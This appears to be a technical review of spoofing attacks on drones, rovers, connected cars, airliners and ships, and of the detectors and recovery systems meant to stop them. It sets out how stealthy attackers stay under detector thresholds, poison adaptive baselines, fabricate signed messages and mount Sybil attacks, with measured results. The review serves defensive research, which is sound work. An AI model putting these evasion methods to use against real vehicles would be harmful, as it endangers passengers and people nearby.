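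They used three kinds of attack. One added small errors to the GPS and gyroscope readings and paused whenever the accumulated error neared the threshold. Another delayed sensor readings by less than the length of the detector's window. The third and most destructive began only when a drone changed mode, for example from level flight to landing. Both detectors predicted these transitions poorly, with errors of up to 14 degrees on the real drones, so their thresholds had to be loose, which allowed an attacker to insert a large error at the most dangerous moment.

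| Real vehicle | Distance off course, control invariants | Distance off course, Kalman filter | Extra mission time from delays | Crashes when attacked during landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk drone, ArduCopter software | 11 m | 8 m | 30% | 2 of 5 |
| Pixhawk drone, PX4 software | 12.5 m | 10 m | 33% | 2 of 5 |
| Sky Viper drone | 15 m | 13 m | 33% | 4 of 5 |
| Aion R1 rover | 11.2 m | 9 m | 65% | Not applicable |

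The drones flew 50-metre missions and the rover drove 36 metres. In simulated 5-kilometre flights, the deviation reached 160 metres when the attacker manipulated both position and tilt control. That is a smaller share of the distance than on the shorter missions, but it would still take a delivery drone to the wrong street.

These results show how much an attacker can do without being detected, but not how easily an outsider could do it. The researchers ran the attacks from altered software libraries on the vehicles, so the attack code could read the controller's inputs and outputs. Someone with a loudspeaker or a radio transmitter would have far less information and control. The researchers estimated the detectors' windows and thresholds themselves, and a defender might choose tighter ones. When they simulated a rover with the much stricter threshold that Choi's team had published for one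 of its vehicles, the attack moved it only 4 metres off course over 50 metres.

Dash and colleagues recommended more accurate models, windows of varying length, and different thresholds for steady flight, take-off and landing. SAVIOR, published the same year, provided a more accurate model and removed the window. A threshold for each flight mode would help most against the landing attack, because the moments when prediction is least accurate would no longer set the tolerance for the whole flight.

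### Why a detector that keeps learning can accept an attack

Thresholds for each mode don't account for changes in the vehicle over time. Bulusu's survey *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that payloads and battery depletion alter a drone's inertia, and that mechanical wear changes how machines respond. A model fitted last year may therefore produce larger residuals today. Continually updating the detector's model of normal behaviour can account for these changes, but it also gives a patient attacker a way to alter what the detector treats as normal.

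Suppose the rover's speed test compares each new residual with a running average of past residuals instead of with zero. After each sample, the average moves one hundredth of the way towards the latest residual. An attacker increases the error in the speed reading by 0.0004 metres per second at every sample. The average lags the residual by at most 0.04 metres per second, which is within the allowance of 0.05, so the sum stays at zero. After 100 seconds, the speed reading is wrong by 0.4 metres per second, eight times the allowance, and the rover's position is wrong by 20 metres.

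With a fixed baseline, the same test would raise the alarm after 17.5 seconds, when the false speed is 0.07 metres per second and the position error is about 60 centimetres. The learning detector adjusts its baseline to slow changes, which lets it cope with a new payload but also makes it miss the attack. From residuals alone, it cannot distinguish a slow change in the vehicle from a slow change in a false signal.

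Choi and colleagues suggested adapting more safely by preparing a separate model for each expected configuration, such as each payload. An attacker can then at most make the detector choose the wrong model from a short list. A designer who wants continuous learning could limit how far the baseline may move, or update it only when an independent source confirms the readings.

### Exposing a hidden offset by turning

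A vehicle can also test its sensors by moving in ways an attacker does not expect. Choi and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a regular self-check, in which the control software would briefly switch settings and put the vehicle through a few manoeuvres. *How Sensor Attacks Transfer Across Lie Groups* (Alisic and Amin, 2026) works out mathematically when an attack that stays hidden during one kind of motion can stay hidden during another.

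Alisic and Amin prove that a false displacement keeps the same physical effect throughout a steady movement only if the displacement and the movement can happen in either order with the same result. If a rover drives straight ahead and then shifts 2 metres to its left, it ends up in the same place as if it had shifted first. If it drives around a bend, the order matters because "left" has changed direction. Any constant forward or sideways offset meets the condition during straight driving, but during a steady turn only a displacement along the vehicle's own curved path does.

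Suppose a spoofer always places a rover 2 metres to the right of its true position. On a straight road, the false track runs parallel to the real one at the same speed, so comparing it with the wheel sensors reveals no error. If the rover then turns left at 5 metres per second on a curve with a 20-metre radius, the false track has a radius of 22 metres, so the reported position moves at 5.5 metres per second while the wheel sensors measure 5. With the settings used above, the cumulative-sum test would raise an alarm at the second sample. On a bend with a 200-metre radius, the difference would be only 0.05 metres per second, and the test would miss it.

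This improves on a passive check because the defender can shrink the undetected region without lowering the threshold, which would add false alarms. The evidence so far is limited to proofs and a simulation of a simple wheeled vehicle. In the analysis, a turn could also severely distort an imperfect attack's physical effect while increasing the detector's residual only modestly, so a manoeuvre may spoil an attack without revealing it. An attacker who can follow the turn in real time can adjust the false signal to match.

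### Flying on after the alarm

When a detector raises an alarm, a rover can usually stop, but a drone has to keep flying or land. Many drones have a fail-safe mode that lands them immediately, but the ground below may be a road or a lake. Dash and colleagues found that some of their larger attacks triggered this mode, and noted that an attacker could use it to choose where the drone lands.

The alternative is to replace the false readings. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) uses a model like the one behind control invariants to build a "software sensor" for each physical one. Each software sensor predicts what its physical counterpart should report, and the vehicle uses that prediction when the physical sensor is under attack. In tests on six vehicles, including a real quadcopter and a real rover, the method prevented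 crashes when multiple sensors were attacked.

A prediction gets worse over time without real measurements to correct it, and how quickly depends on which sensor is missing. A drone without GPS can still use its gyroscopes to stay level, so its position may drift quite slowly. Losing the gyroscopes is more serious, because an error of 0.3 degrees in a hovering drone's estimated tilt causes an unnoticed sideways acceleration of about 0.05 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, that moves the drone 2.5 metres in ten seconds and more than 22 metres in thirty.

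Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tested a recovery method that ignores every sensor. The method, an earlier design by another group, assumes that all sensor readings are false and steers from the last trusted state. The team attacked a drone's GPS and accelerometer but not its other three types of sensor. During a 25-second attack at take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 because the recovery software underestimated its height. During a 30-second attack at landing, it took about 20 seconds longer to come down and landed 15 metres from its destination. The recovery method had disconnected the drone's barometer, which measures height from air pressure, although neither attack targeted it.

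The team's system, DeLorean, therefore first tries to identify the sensors giving false readings. When the detector raises an alarm, DeLorean looks for sudden changes in each quantity the drone tracks, such as its height, heading or speed, and estimates the probability that each related sensor is under attack. It replaces only the suspect sensors' readings with estimates based on earlier trusted states and the equations of motion, and continues to use real measurements from the remaining sensors.

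In attacks on several sensors at once, this diagnosis identified the attacked sensors 96% of the time and wrongly flagged sound ones 5% of the time. Vehicles recovered in 93% of cases. Compared with the method that disconnects everything, they strayed less than half as far and their missions lost less than half as much time. DeLorean also triggered about a quarter as many needless recoveries as three alternative diagnosis methods, because it starts recovery only if the diagnosis confirms the detector's alarm. A needless recovery can itself endanger the drone, as the disconnected barometer shows.

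The success rates should be read with some caution because the team counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. That margin is reasonable for a drone with ordinary GPS, but some of the stealthy attacks in the 2020 tests moved vehicles only 8 or 9 metres. DeLorean's reported 100% success against stealthy attacks could therefore include errors large enough to matter when delivering a parcel to a doorstep. The team also assumed that the route had no obstacles.

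DeLorean needs a trustworthy history to recover from. It records the vehicle's states in successive windows, and after an alarm it discards the current window and uses the one before. The windows are long enough for its detectors to catch a stealthy attack within a single window, so the previous one should be clean. This works for a slow attack that eventually raises an alarm. A bias that stays within the detector's allowance never raises one, so recovery never starts. If a larger attack later sets off the alarm, the recorded history will already contain the earlier error.

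## Correctly signed but false messages between vehicles

A drone can check its sensor readings against its own commands, but a car that receives a radio message from another car does not have the sender's commands to check the message against. A digital signature lets the car reject messages from unapproved senders, but an approved sender can still sign a false message, so the car also has to judge the content.

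### What vehicles broadcast

Connected cars in North America broadcast a Basic Safety Message ten times a second, giving their position, speed, heading and brake status. European cars send a similar message at up to the same rate. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes two other types of message. One warns of hazards such as accidents, and the other lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Roadside units also broadcast messages, and a later section covers a false speed limit that reaches a language model this way.

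### How the certificates work

The sender signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to an approved device. The North American system for managing certificates works in five steps.

Enrolment normally happens once. The manufacturer shows that the car's radio unit meets the standard, and an authority gives the unit a long-term enrolment certificate. The car doesn't broadcast this certificate, because anyone with a few roadside receivers could then track the car.

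Next, the car uses its enrolment certificate to request batches of short-lived pseudonym certificates, which don't identify the car or its owner. A car typically holds about twenty for each week and switches between them every few minutes. One office checks that the car is entitled to certificates and another issues them, so neither office alone can link a certificate to a car.

To send a message, the car adds the time, signs the whole message with the private key for its current pseudonym, and attaches the certificate or a short reference to it. The receiver checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, is still valid and permits this type of message. It also checks the signature to detect altered messages and the time to detect old recordings.

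The last step is revocation. Cars can report suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority. If it decides a car is at fault, the separate offices combine their records to find that car's pseudonyms, and the authority publishes a revocation list with a short entry from which receivers can work out all the car's remaining pseudonyms. The European system instead refuses to issue the car new certificates and lets the old ones expire. Both methods take far longer than the tenth of a second between messages, so revocation can protect later victims but not the first one.

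### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a certified key signed exactly this message, but not that the content is true or that two certificates belong to two different cars.

The relevant attacker is therefore an insider with valid keys, such as an owner who has altered the software of an enrolled car. An unmodified car can also send signed false messages if someone spoofs its satellite receiver, because it treats the false position as real. A drone that signs a false sensor report for its swarm creates the same problem.

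Gaber and colleagues simulated an hour of city traffic with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers. They switched message signing off, but an insider could have signed the same false speed reports. In one crash, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second, and the car behind it accelerated and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. A real car's radar would probably have prevented this, but the simulated cars skipped the usual safe-speed check while acting on messages. The simulation produced 105 collisions with false speed and motion reports, compared with 66 when nobody attacked. Only 17 of the 105 involved a car that was acting on a false message at the time, and the team ran each case only once.

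Another sequence from the simulation would be harder to defend against. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A began to move in response. Car A truthfully broadcast its own movement, and car B then moved off as well. Car B could not have found anything false in car A's message.

### Checking the content

The simplest content checks test invariants using only the messages and the receiver's own position. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, compared four of these checks on a public dataset they built for the purpose. It contains 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, in which up to 30% of the vehicles falsify their positions in one of five ways.

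| Check | What makes a message suspicious | A false message that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The claimed position is too far away for the radio to reach | A false position within radio range |
| Sudden appearance | An unknown sender first appears close by | A false position from a sender already in contact |
| Speed | The claimed speed doesn't match the distance between two reported positions | A true position with a constant offset |
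| Movement | The sender has hardly moved | Positions that jump about at random |

Checks on consistency over time are weak against a constant offset. In this attack, the sender adds 250 metres to one coordinate and subtracts 150 from the other, which puts its reported position about 290 metres from the real one. The false track has the same shape and speed as the true one, so the speed and movement checks cannot tell them apart. Only 30% of the movement check's alarms were correct, no better than picking messages at random. The speed check worked well when the offset changed randomly with every message, but it also raised false alarms when honest cars braked for traffic lights, because their speed changed between messages. The range and speed checks caught different attacks, which supports using both.

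A receiver can also compare messages from neighbouring cars. If four cars report driving through the spot where a fifth claims to be parked, at least one report is wrong. Finally, the receiver can check a message against its own sensors. If a sender claims to be 30 metres ahead in the same lane, the receiver's radar should show a vehicle there.

### Detection and false alarms on VeReMi

Newer detectors learn from examples instead of using fixed rules. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained a detector that uses a sequence of messages and its earlier decisions. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. They used *VeReMi Extension*, a larger version of the dataset with more attacks and realistic sensor errors. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of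 alarms that are correct with the share of false messages detected. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Attack | Sequence detector | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Same false position every time | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Constant offset from the true position | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True content, deliberately delayed | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Delayed messages are the hardest to detect, probably because everything in them was true a moment earlier.

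Sedar and Kalalas don't report false-alarm rates, but their figures allow an estimate. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), 30% of the vehicles in the dataset misbehave. If the share of false messages is the same, XGBoost caught about 94% of the constant-offset messages but flagged about 29% of honest ones. The sequence detector's accuracy of 0.99 on that attack implies a false-alarm rate of no more than about 2%.

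A 2% false alarm rate is high for a busy road. In the densest traffic of the original dataset, where each sender transmitted once a second, a car received about ten messages a second on average. At the standard American rate of ten transmissions a second, it would receive about a hundred, and about two of them would set off false alarms every second. A receiver could wait for several alarms about the same sender before acting, but that would delay its response.

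The sequence detector was also easier to fool. Sedar and Kalalas simulated an attacker who knows the typical values of honest data and uses them to fill gaps left by lost or blocked readings. In tests on the random-speed attack, this evaded the sequence detector 58–78% of the time and XGBoost between less than 1% and 35% of the time. However, adding gaps to complete data hurt XGBoost more. Its score fell abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83, while the sequence detector's declined gradually to 0.93. The attacks in the dataset may also be too easy to detect, since those in its 2026 successor, *VeReMi NextGen*, are harder to detect than the Extension's, according to the successor's developers.

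### Fabricated data in collaborative perception

In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They can send raw lidar points, lists of detected objects, or feature maps, which are grids of numbers from an intermediate stage of the detection software. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested attacks by one dishonest participant on all three kinds of sharing.

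The attacker controls one car, has valid credentials and knows the detection software, because every participant runs a copy. The experiments used 300 simulated scenes for adding a fake vehicle and 300 for hiding a real one. Each scene had three to five connected cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim. For raw lidar data, the attacker calculated the points its sensor would have recorded in the altered scene, so the false data looked physically realistic.

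| Data the cars share | Fake vehicle appears | Real vehicle disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for a fake vehicle was lenient because any overlap between a detected object and the intended location counted as success. Hiding a vehicle from shared lists almost always failed because an honest car could still report it. When cars share raw points or feature maps, however, the software merges true and false data before detecting objects, so the false data can outweigh an honest car's data. The Kalman filter in the spoofed taxi had the same weakness.

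The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and replayed the scenes with false data through Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scene, a fake vehicle made the car stop during a right turn. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle until it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

The team's defence, CAD, requires each car to share a simple map as well as its sensor data. The map divides the road into occupied, free and unknown areas. An area is occupied if the lidar detects an object there, and free if the laser reaches the ground without hitting an object. Areas behind obstacles or more than 50 metres away are unknown. Each receiving car adjusts the maps for differences in timing and looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps, giving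 priority to its own map.

The second check compares the merged map with the objects the software has detected. A detected vehicle in free space is probably fake, while an occupied area without a detected vehicle suggests someone has hidden one. An attacker can pass the first check by sharing an honest map, but the false data still has to change the list of detected objects, and honest maps can contradict that change.

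CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results for the simulated scenes show that it detected 81–84% of the new attacks, with false-alarm rates of 2.0–5.6%. When the fake object was a pedestrian, the false-alarm rate rose to 14.5%, because ordinary mapping errors are large compared with a person. The whole check took 92 milliseconds, just within one lidar cycle. In the replayed Mcity scenes, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

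Much of the protection came from the receiver's own sensors. A car using only its own map could still find 70–78% of the fake or mistaken objects, compared with 80–85% using everyone's maps. Sharing maps helped more with missing objects, raising the share found from 24–29% to 38–43%. These figures include ordinary detection errors as well as attacks.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

CAD works best against attackers who make a whole vehicle appear or disappear. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) instead made a real vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres to allow for mapping errors. If a car 4 metres long appears half a metre to one side, the conflict covers only 2 square metres. CAD detected 4.6% of shifts this small.

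Half a metre can be enough because the victim's software uses recent positions to predict where each vehicle is going. Over several frames, small sideways shifts can look like the start of a lane change. In a driving simulator, these shifts caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. When the attacker reported a stopped vehicle as outside the victim's lane, the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs. Like the slow attacks on drones, this attack stays within the margin the defence must allow for honest errors.

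Trust scores did no better. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, 2025) presents MATE, a system that estimates how trustworthy each participant is and weights its data accordingly. In city simulations, MATE significantly reduced the effect of fake, missing and shifted objects. But in the 2026 tests, it detected no more than 5% of the position attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. The shifted vehicle still looked plausible, so the attacker's score hardly changed. Pseudonym changes also make trust scores harder to maintain, because a receiver that cannot link a car's old and new certificates has to restart the car's score.

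PoseGuard, the new defence in the 2026 paper, examines individual vehicles instead of the whole scene. It selects those that could affect the car's planned path and checks whether their positions in the shared data differ from those measured by the car's own sensors. If a vehicle's positions differ, PoseGuard compares each participant's feature data for that location. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 58–84% of the gradual attacks in simulated data and 49–53% in real-world data.

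However, PoseGuard mainly detects amplification. The strongest attacks enlarge the false features to up to three times their normal size to outweigh honest cars. In single-frame tests on simulated data, attacks without amplification still moved the vehicle close to the intended position in 42–68% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9–15% of them. The paper also leaves open how a car should recover after an alarm.

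### Do existing detectors use the receiver's own sensors?

Some existing intrusion detectors for vehicle messages compare reported positions with the receiver's lidar, radar or cameras, although *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, August 2026) claims that none do. Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe MISO-V, a 2021 detector, as checking messages against local sensors, and Gaber and colleagues report that it was designed to detect fake vehicles in falsified safety messages. Zhang and colleagues also tested a 2019 design that compares the final list of objects with the receiver's own map of occupied space. CAD and PoseGuard use the receiver's sensors too.

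The original VeReMi dataset records the messages a car receives and the car's own position, but no radar, lidar or camera data. A detector that uses only this dataset therefore cannot check the messages against data from those sensors.

### When the majority is wrong

When cars send conflicting reports about a place, believing the majority works only if most of the reports come from honest cars that can see that place.

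Colluding senders can outvote honest ones on a quiet road. One honest car with a clear view can still reveal a conflict under CAD, which doesn't simply count votes, but adding a second attacker reduced CAD's detection rate by 5% on average. According to the CAD paper, voting may fail to identify the liar when honest cars are in the minority. A lone attacker can also make voting useless by sending false data only to the victim, since the other cars never receive the data and can't dispute it.

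One sender can also pretend to be many, which is called a Sybil attack. The privacy system makes this easier, because an altered car may hold about twenty pseudonyms that are all valid at once. If three honest cars report an empty lane and the attacker uses every pseudonym to report a stopped lorry, the vote is twenty to three for the lorry. Medam suggests identifying radios by the physical characteristics of their signals, because checking certificates cannot stop this attack. A car's own view of the lane would also help, because extra certificates don't change what its sensors detect.

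The hardest case is an object that only one car can see. In the simulated scenes used to test CAD, honest maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. But every scene had at least three connected cars, and coverage could be much lower on a road with only two. If one of them reports a child behind a parked van, the other may have no way to check. Sharing sensor data is most useful when only one car can see an object, so requiring confirmation from a second car would discard some of the most valuable warnings.

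Medam's proposed system would pass uncertain messages to a roadside unit, which could compare reports from several vehicles within 50 milliseconds. The design is untested, and the roadside unit may not be able to see behind the van either. A car could slow down whenever it receives an unconfirmed warning. This would do little harm if the warning were false, but it would let any insider slow the traffic.

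## False satellite positions in aircraft and ships

Most research on false sensor data uses simulators, recordings or the researchers' own vehicles. Airliners and merchant ships receive false satellite signals in ordinary service, mostly because their routes pass near wars. Nobody is aiming the signals at civil aircraft, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations. Airliners' experience is therefore good evidence about crude spoofing over wide areas, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who has studied the aircraft.

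### How common spoofing is

The most detailed count is in *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation that analyses automatic logs from 886 of the company's long-haul airliners between June 2024 and May 2025. Of 305,510 flights, 90,532 (about 30%) had some satellite-navigation trouble. In 72% of those cases the receiver lost the signal, as happens when jamming drowns out the satellites with noise. Another 19% (roughly 17,000 flights) had position errors, and 9% (roughly 8,000) had the wrong date or time. Some of the position errors were probably not spoofing, because the category includes heights that the receiver had marked as imprecise. The 30% figure applies only to these long-haul aircraft, not to aviation in general.

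Other counts measure different things. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), from an association of flight crews and dispatchers, put the number of spoofed flights at 41,000 in the month to 15 August 2024. More recently, the researcher Benoit Figuet told ABC17 News that interference of all kinds affects around 900 flights a day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency received about 6,000 reports of spoofing in 2025, a quarter of them from aircraft on approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). That page summarises an Aviation Week article, but Aviation Week's *Spoofing* dates the 6,000 reports to 2024. The summary also puts the true number at 50 times the reported one, or about 800 a day, which is the same order of magnitude as the other estimates.

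On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 regions of airspace, from Helsinki to Mogadishu, where interference had affected aircraft in the previous week. It reported spoofing in six of them.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or turned up more than 5 kilometres from their predicted position. A case counted only if at least 70% of a ship's readings over half an hour failed one of these tests and other ships nearby showed the same problem. The team found 31 areas where the problem persisted, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. The method is deliberately strict, and it would miss a false position that moved slowly across open water.

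### One false position in an airliner

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 11,000 metres when false satellite signals place it on the ground at an airport 200 kilometres away, on the wrong date. The airliner carries more than one satellite receiver, but they all pick up the same signals and show the same wrong position and date.

The navigation computer, which pilots call the flight management system, has the most data to check a false position against, because it also receives an inertial position and often distances from radio beacons. Murphy notes that some aircraft systems make such checks, but that engineers designed these checks for failed signals, and that their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified". If the computer accepts the false position, the map on the pilots' screens jumps by miles. The aircraft could also begin to turn unexpectedly, according to The Irish Times' *You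 can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025).

The aircraft's clock takes its time from the same receivers, and the first sign of trouble pilots see is often the clock running backwards. Many functions use the date and time without checking them against another source, including the data link that carries text messages between pilots and controllers. Boeing lists invalid and missing messages on that link among the observed effects, so a false navigation signal can also disrupt communication.

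The ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored terrain map and sounds a "pull up" warning if a hill lies ahead. A false position can trigger this warning at cruising height, with no terrain ahead. Pilots who obey it climb without first telling the controllers, and may climb towards another aircraft. Murphy reports that a European task force considered these false warnings the most severe risk in the cockpit.

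The aircraft also broadcasts its satellite position to controllers and nearby aircraft through a system called ADS-B. Like the honest car that signs a spoofed position, it sends false information in a correctly formatted message. EASA can sometimes catch the error from the ground by computing each aircraft's speed between successive broadcasts and looking for physically impossible values.

Several aircraft instruments work without satellites. Air pressure gives height and airspeed, a radio altimeter measures the distance to the ground below, and the instrument landing system guides the aircraft along radio beams from the runway. Comparing their readings with the satellite receiver's can reveal a false signal. If the airspeed is 250 metres per second and the satellite receiver reports a ground speed of zero, the aircraft would need a headwind of 900 kilometres an hour for both to be correct.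 But Murphy warns that the other radio receivers are "also potential attack surfaces".

### When GPS keeps correcting the backup

An inertial unit starts from a known position at the gate and adds up every acceleration and rotation. Radio signals cannot affect it, so it is the obvious reference against spoofing, but its small errors accumulate, often to a mile or more per hour of flight. Many aircraft therefore run it in a hybrid mode, in which a Kalman filter continually corrects the inertial position with GPS.

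Suppose a spoofer moves the false position away from the true one by 2 metres every second, and the hybrid unit closes one hundredth of the gap each second. The gap settles at about 200 metres, which is small beside the error an inertial unit normally builds up on a long flight. After half an hour the positions look like this:

| Source | Error | Disagreement with the false GPS position |
|---|---|---|
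| False GPS | 3.6 km | None |
| Hybrid inertial unit | 3.4 km | 0.2 km |
| Inertial unit left alone, drifting one nautical mile an hour | 0.9 km | At least 2.7 km |

The unit that GPS does not correct is normally less accurate, but here it is the only one that could expose the attack. Real hybrid units also use GPS to estimate the errors of their own sensors, so a unit that has used false GPS data may keep drifting the wrong way after the crew disconnects GPS.

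A hybrid unit can reject the sudden jumps that untargeted spoofing usually causes, but evidently not reliably, since EASA lists deviations in hybrid positions among the common symptoms. It is better to also maintain a purely inertial position alongside the hybrid one. Even then, Murphy recommends falling back on inertial navigation only for outages "of limited duration".

Ground beacons also depend on satellites, though less visibly. An aircraft sends a pulse to a beacon and times the reply to measure its distance. Two or more distances fix its position without GPS, but technicians have to check the beacons with calibration flights. According to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), interference has disrupted those flights too in very severe cases. The beacons would keep working for a while without these checks,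 but years of interference would be a problem, and the plan assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

### Crews and controllers as defence layers

According to the same plan, no quick technical fix exists for every type of aircraft, so for now much of the defence is procedural. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group, published a list of steps for crews to take in addition to the manufacturer's instructions, but each step closes only one of the paths of attack.

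| Step | What it protects | What it leaves exposed, or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deselect GPS in the navigation computer | The position used to fly the route | The ground-proximity warning and the weather radar still receive the false position |
| Turn off the inertial units' hybrid mode | The inertial position | Ordinary drift builds up |
| Set the clock to internal time | Text messages to and from controllers | Some clocks have no such setting |
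| Switch off the terrain look-ahead at cruising height, if the operator allows it | The crew, from false orders to pull up | A real warning, if nobody switches it back on before the descent |

The first row is the easiest to misunderstand. A crew that has deselected GPS could reasonably think the aircraft has stopped using it, and would then trust the next "pull up" warning more than they should.

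Turning off hybrid mode helps most before the aircraft enters the affected area, because afterwards the inertial position may already be wrong. Some receivers stay contaminated after the aircraft has left. In Murphy's logs, 92% of affected flights recovered before landing, but about 7,000 landed without fully recovering.

The effect of false alarms on pilots may be the most serious limit on this layer. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told ABC17 News that the warnings were becoming "normalized" and that he feared pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems. A designer can loosen a detector's threshold and calculate the effect, but nobody chooses how much a pilot distrusts warnings after thirty false instructions to climb. The pilot may still distrust them on approach, when a real warning leaves only seconds to react.

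Controllers can help because ground radar measures an aircraft's direction and distance without satellites. They can give a lost crew headings to fly, but only one aircraft at a time, and this takes attention away from the others. For this reason, EASA added controller capacity to its safety bulletin in July 2026, along with standard phrases for pilots and controllers. Where controllers rely on ADS-B instead of radar, they receive the same false position as the crew. The US Government Accountability Office also warned in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that an attacker could send fake messages cancelling clearances over the text channel between controllers and crews, because the channel's authentication is weak.

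### Galileo's delayed keys

Checking that a signal came from a real satellite would stop some of these errors before they reached any other system. Europe's Galileo satellites have supported this check since 24 July 2025. Millions of receivers have to check the signal, and if each one held the secret key, anyone who extracted it could forge messages. Galileo avoids this by publishing each key only after the satellite has used it.

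1. The operators generate a long chain of keys. Each key is the result of applying a one-way function to the key that follows it, so anyone can compute backwards along the chain but nobody can work out the next key. They sign the start of the chain with a digital signature that every receiver can check.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation message, which contains its orbit and clock data, and a short tag computed from that message and a key that is still secret.
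3. The receiver stores the message and the tag. It cannot check them yet.
4. About half a minute later, the satellite discloses the key. The receiver applies the one-way function until it arrives at a key it already trusts, which proves that the new key belongs to the chain.
5. The receiver computes the tag for itself. If the result matches the stored tag, the message is genuine.

The order is essential because anyone can compute a valid tag once the key is public. The receiver must therefore know that the message and tag arrived before the key's release. According to equipment maker Safran's manual *Testing a Receiver's Galileo OSNMA Capability Using Skydel*, this requires a clock accurate to within 30 seconds. The clock should not be set from the signals it is helping to check.

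The tag authenticates the message but not the signal's arrival time, which determines the position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore retransmit a genuine message with altered timing and still pass authentication. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance, and the 30-second clock check is far too coarse to detect it. The tags do make forgery harder, because an attacker cannot predict them and has to wait for the real ones.

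A second Galileo service will authenticate the ranging code, the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The operators were still qualifying the service's critical elements in August 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Authenticating the code will not stop a relay that delays the entire signal, because the relayed code is still genuine.

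None of this helps today's airliners much. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service to uses that do not affect the safety of life, unless certified systems complement it. Murphy expects the first certifiable standard for aircraft receivers that combine several satellite systems in early 2027. Airlines will then have to buy receivers that meet it.

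### A container ship aground near Jeddah

On a ship, the satellite receiver feeds the electronic chart, the radar display and AIS, the radio system that broadcasts the ship's identity and position. Extra receivers help only if their positions are compared. In 2022, with no attack involved, one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* malfunctioned, and its false position appeared on all of the ship's navigation displays. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that the ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

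The best-known suspected case of spoofing is the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. The ship was stuck for more than five weeks. Before it ran aground, its AIS position jumped by large distances and was at one point some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Other vessels had reported interference in the Red Sea the day before. Raymaker and colleagues later found the same pattern at the same place in data from January 2025.

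There is good evidence that the ship was broadcasting false positions in an area with a history of spoofing, but it is less certain that a false position put it on the reef. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites several independent analyses that found this likely, but notes that the owner has not publicly confirmed it. No officer would steer by a position 80 kilometres inland, so if spoofing did cause the grounding, the harmful error was probably smaller and more believable, or the crew had lost a usable position and misjudged where they were. AIS data cannot settle this because they do not record what the officers were looking at, or whether they checked the radar, the depth sounder and the view from the bridge.

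### What incidents can show about layering

Incidents are a good source of evidence about dependencies that designers overlooked. A single ground-proximity alarm after the crew has deselected GPS is enough to prove that the navigation and ground-proximity systems share an input. Incident records can also show a flight losing one defence layer after another.

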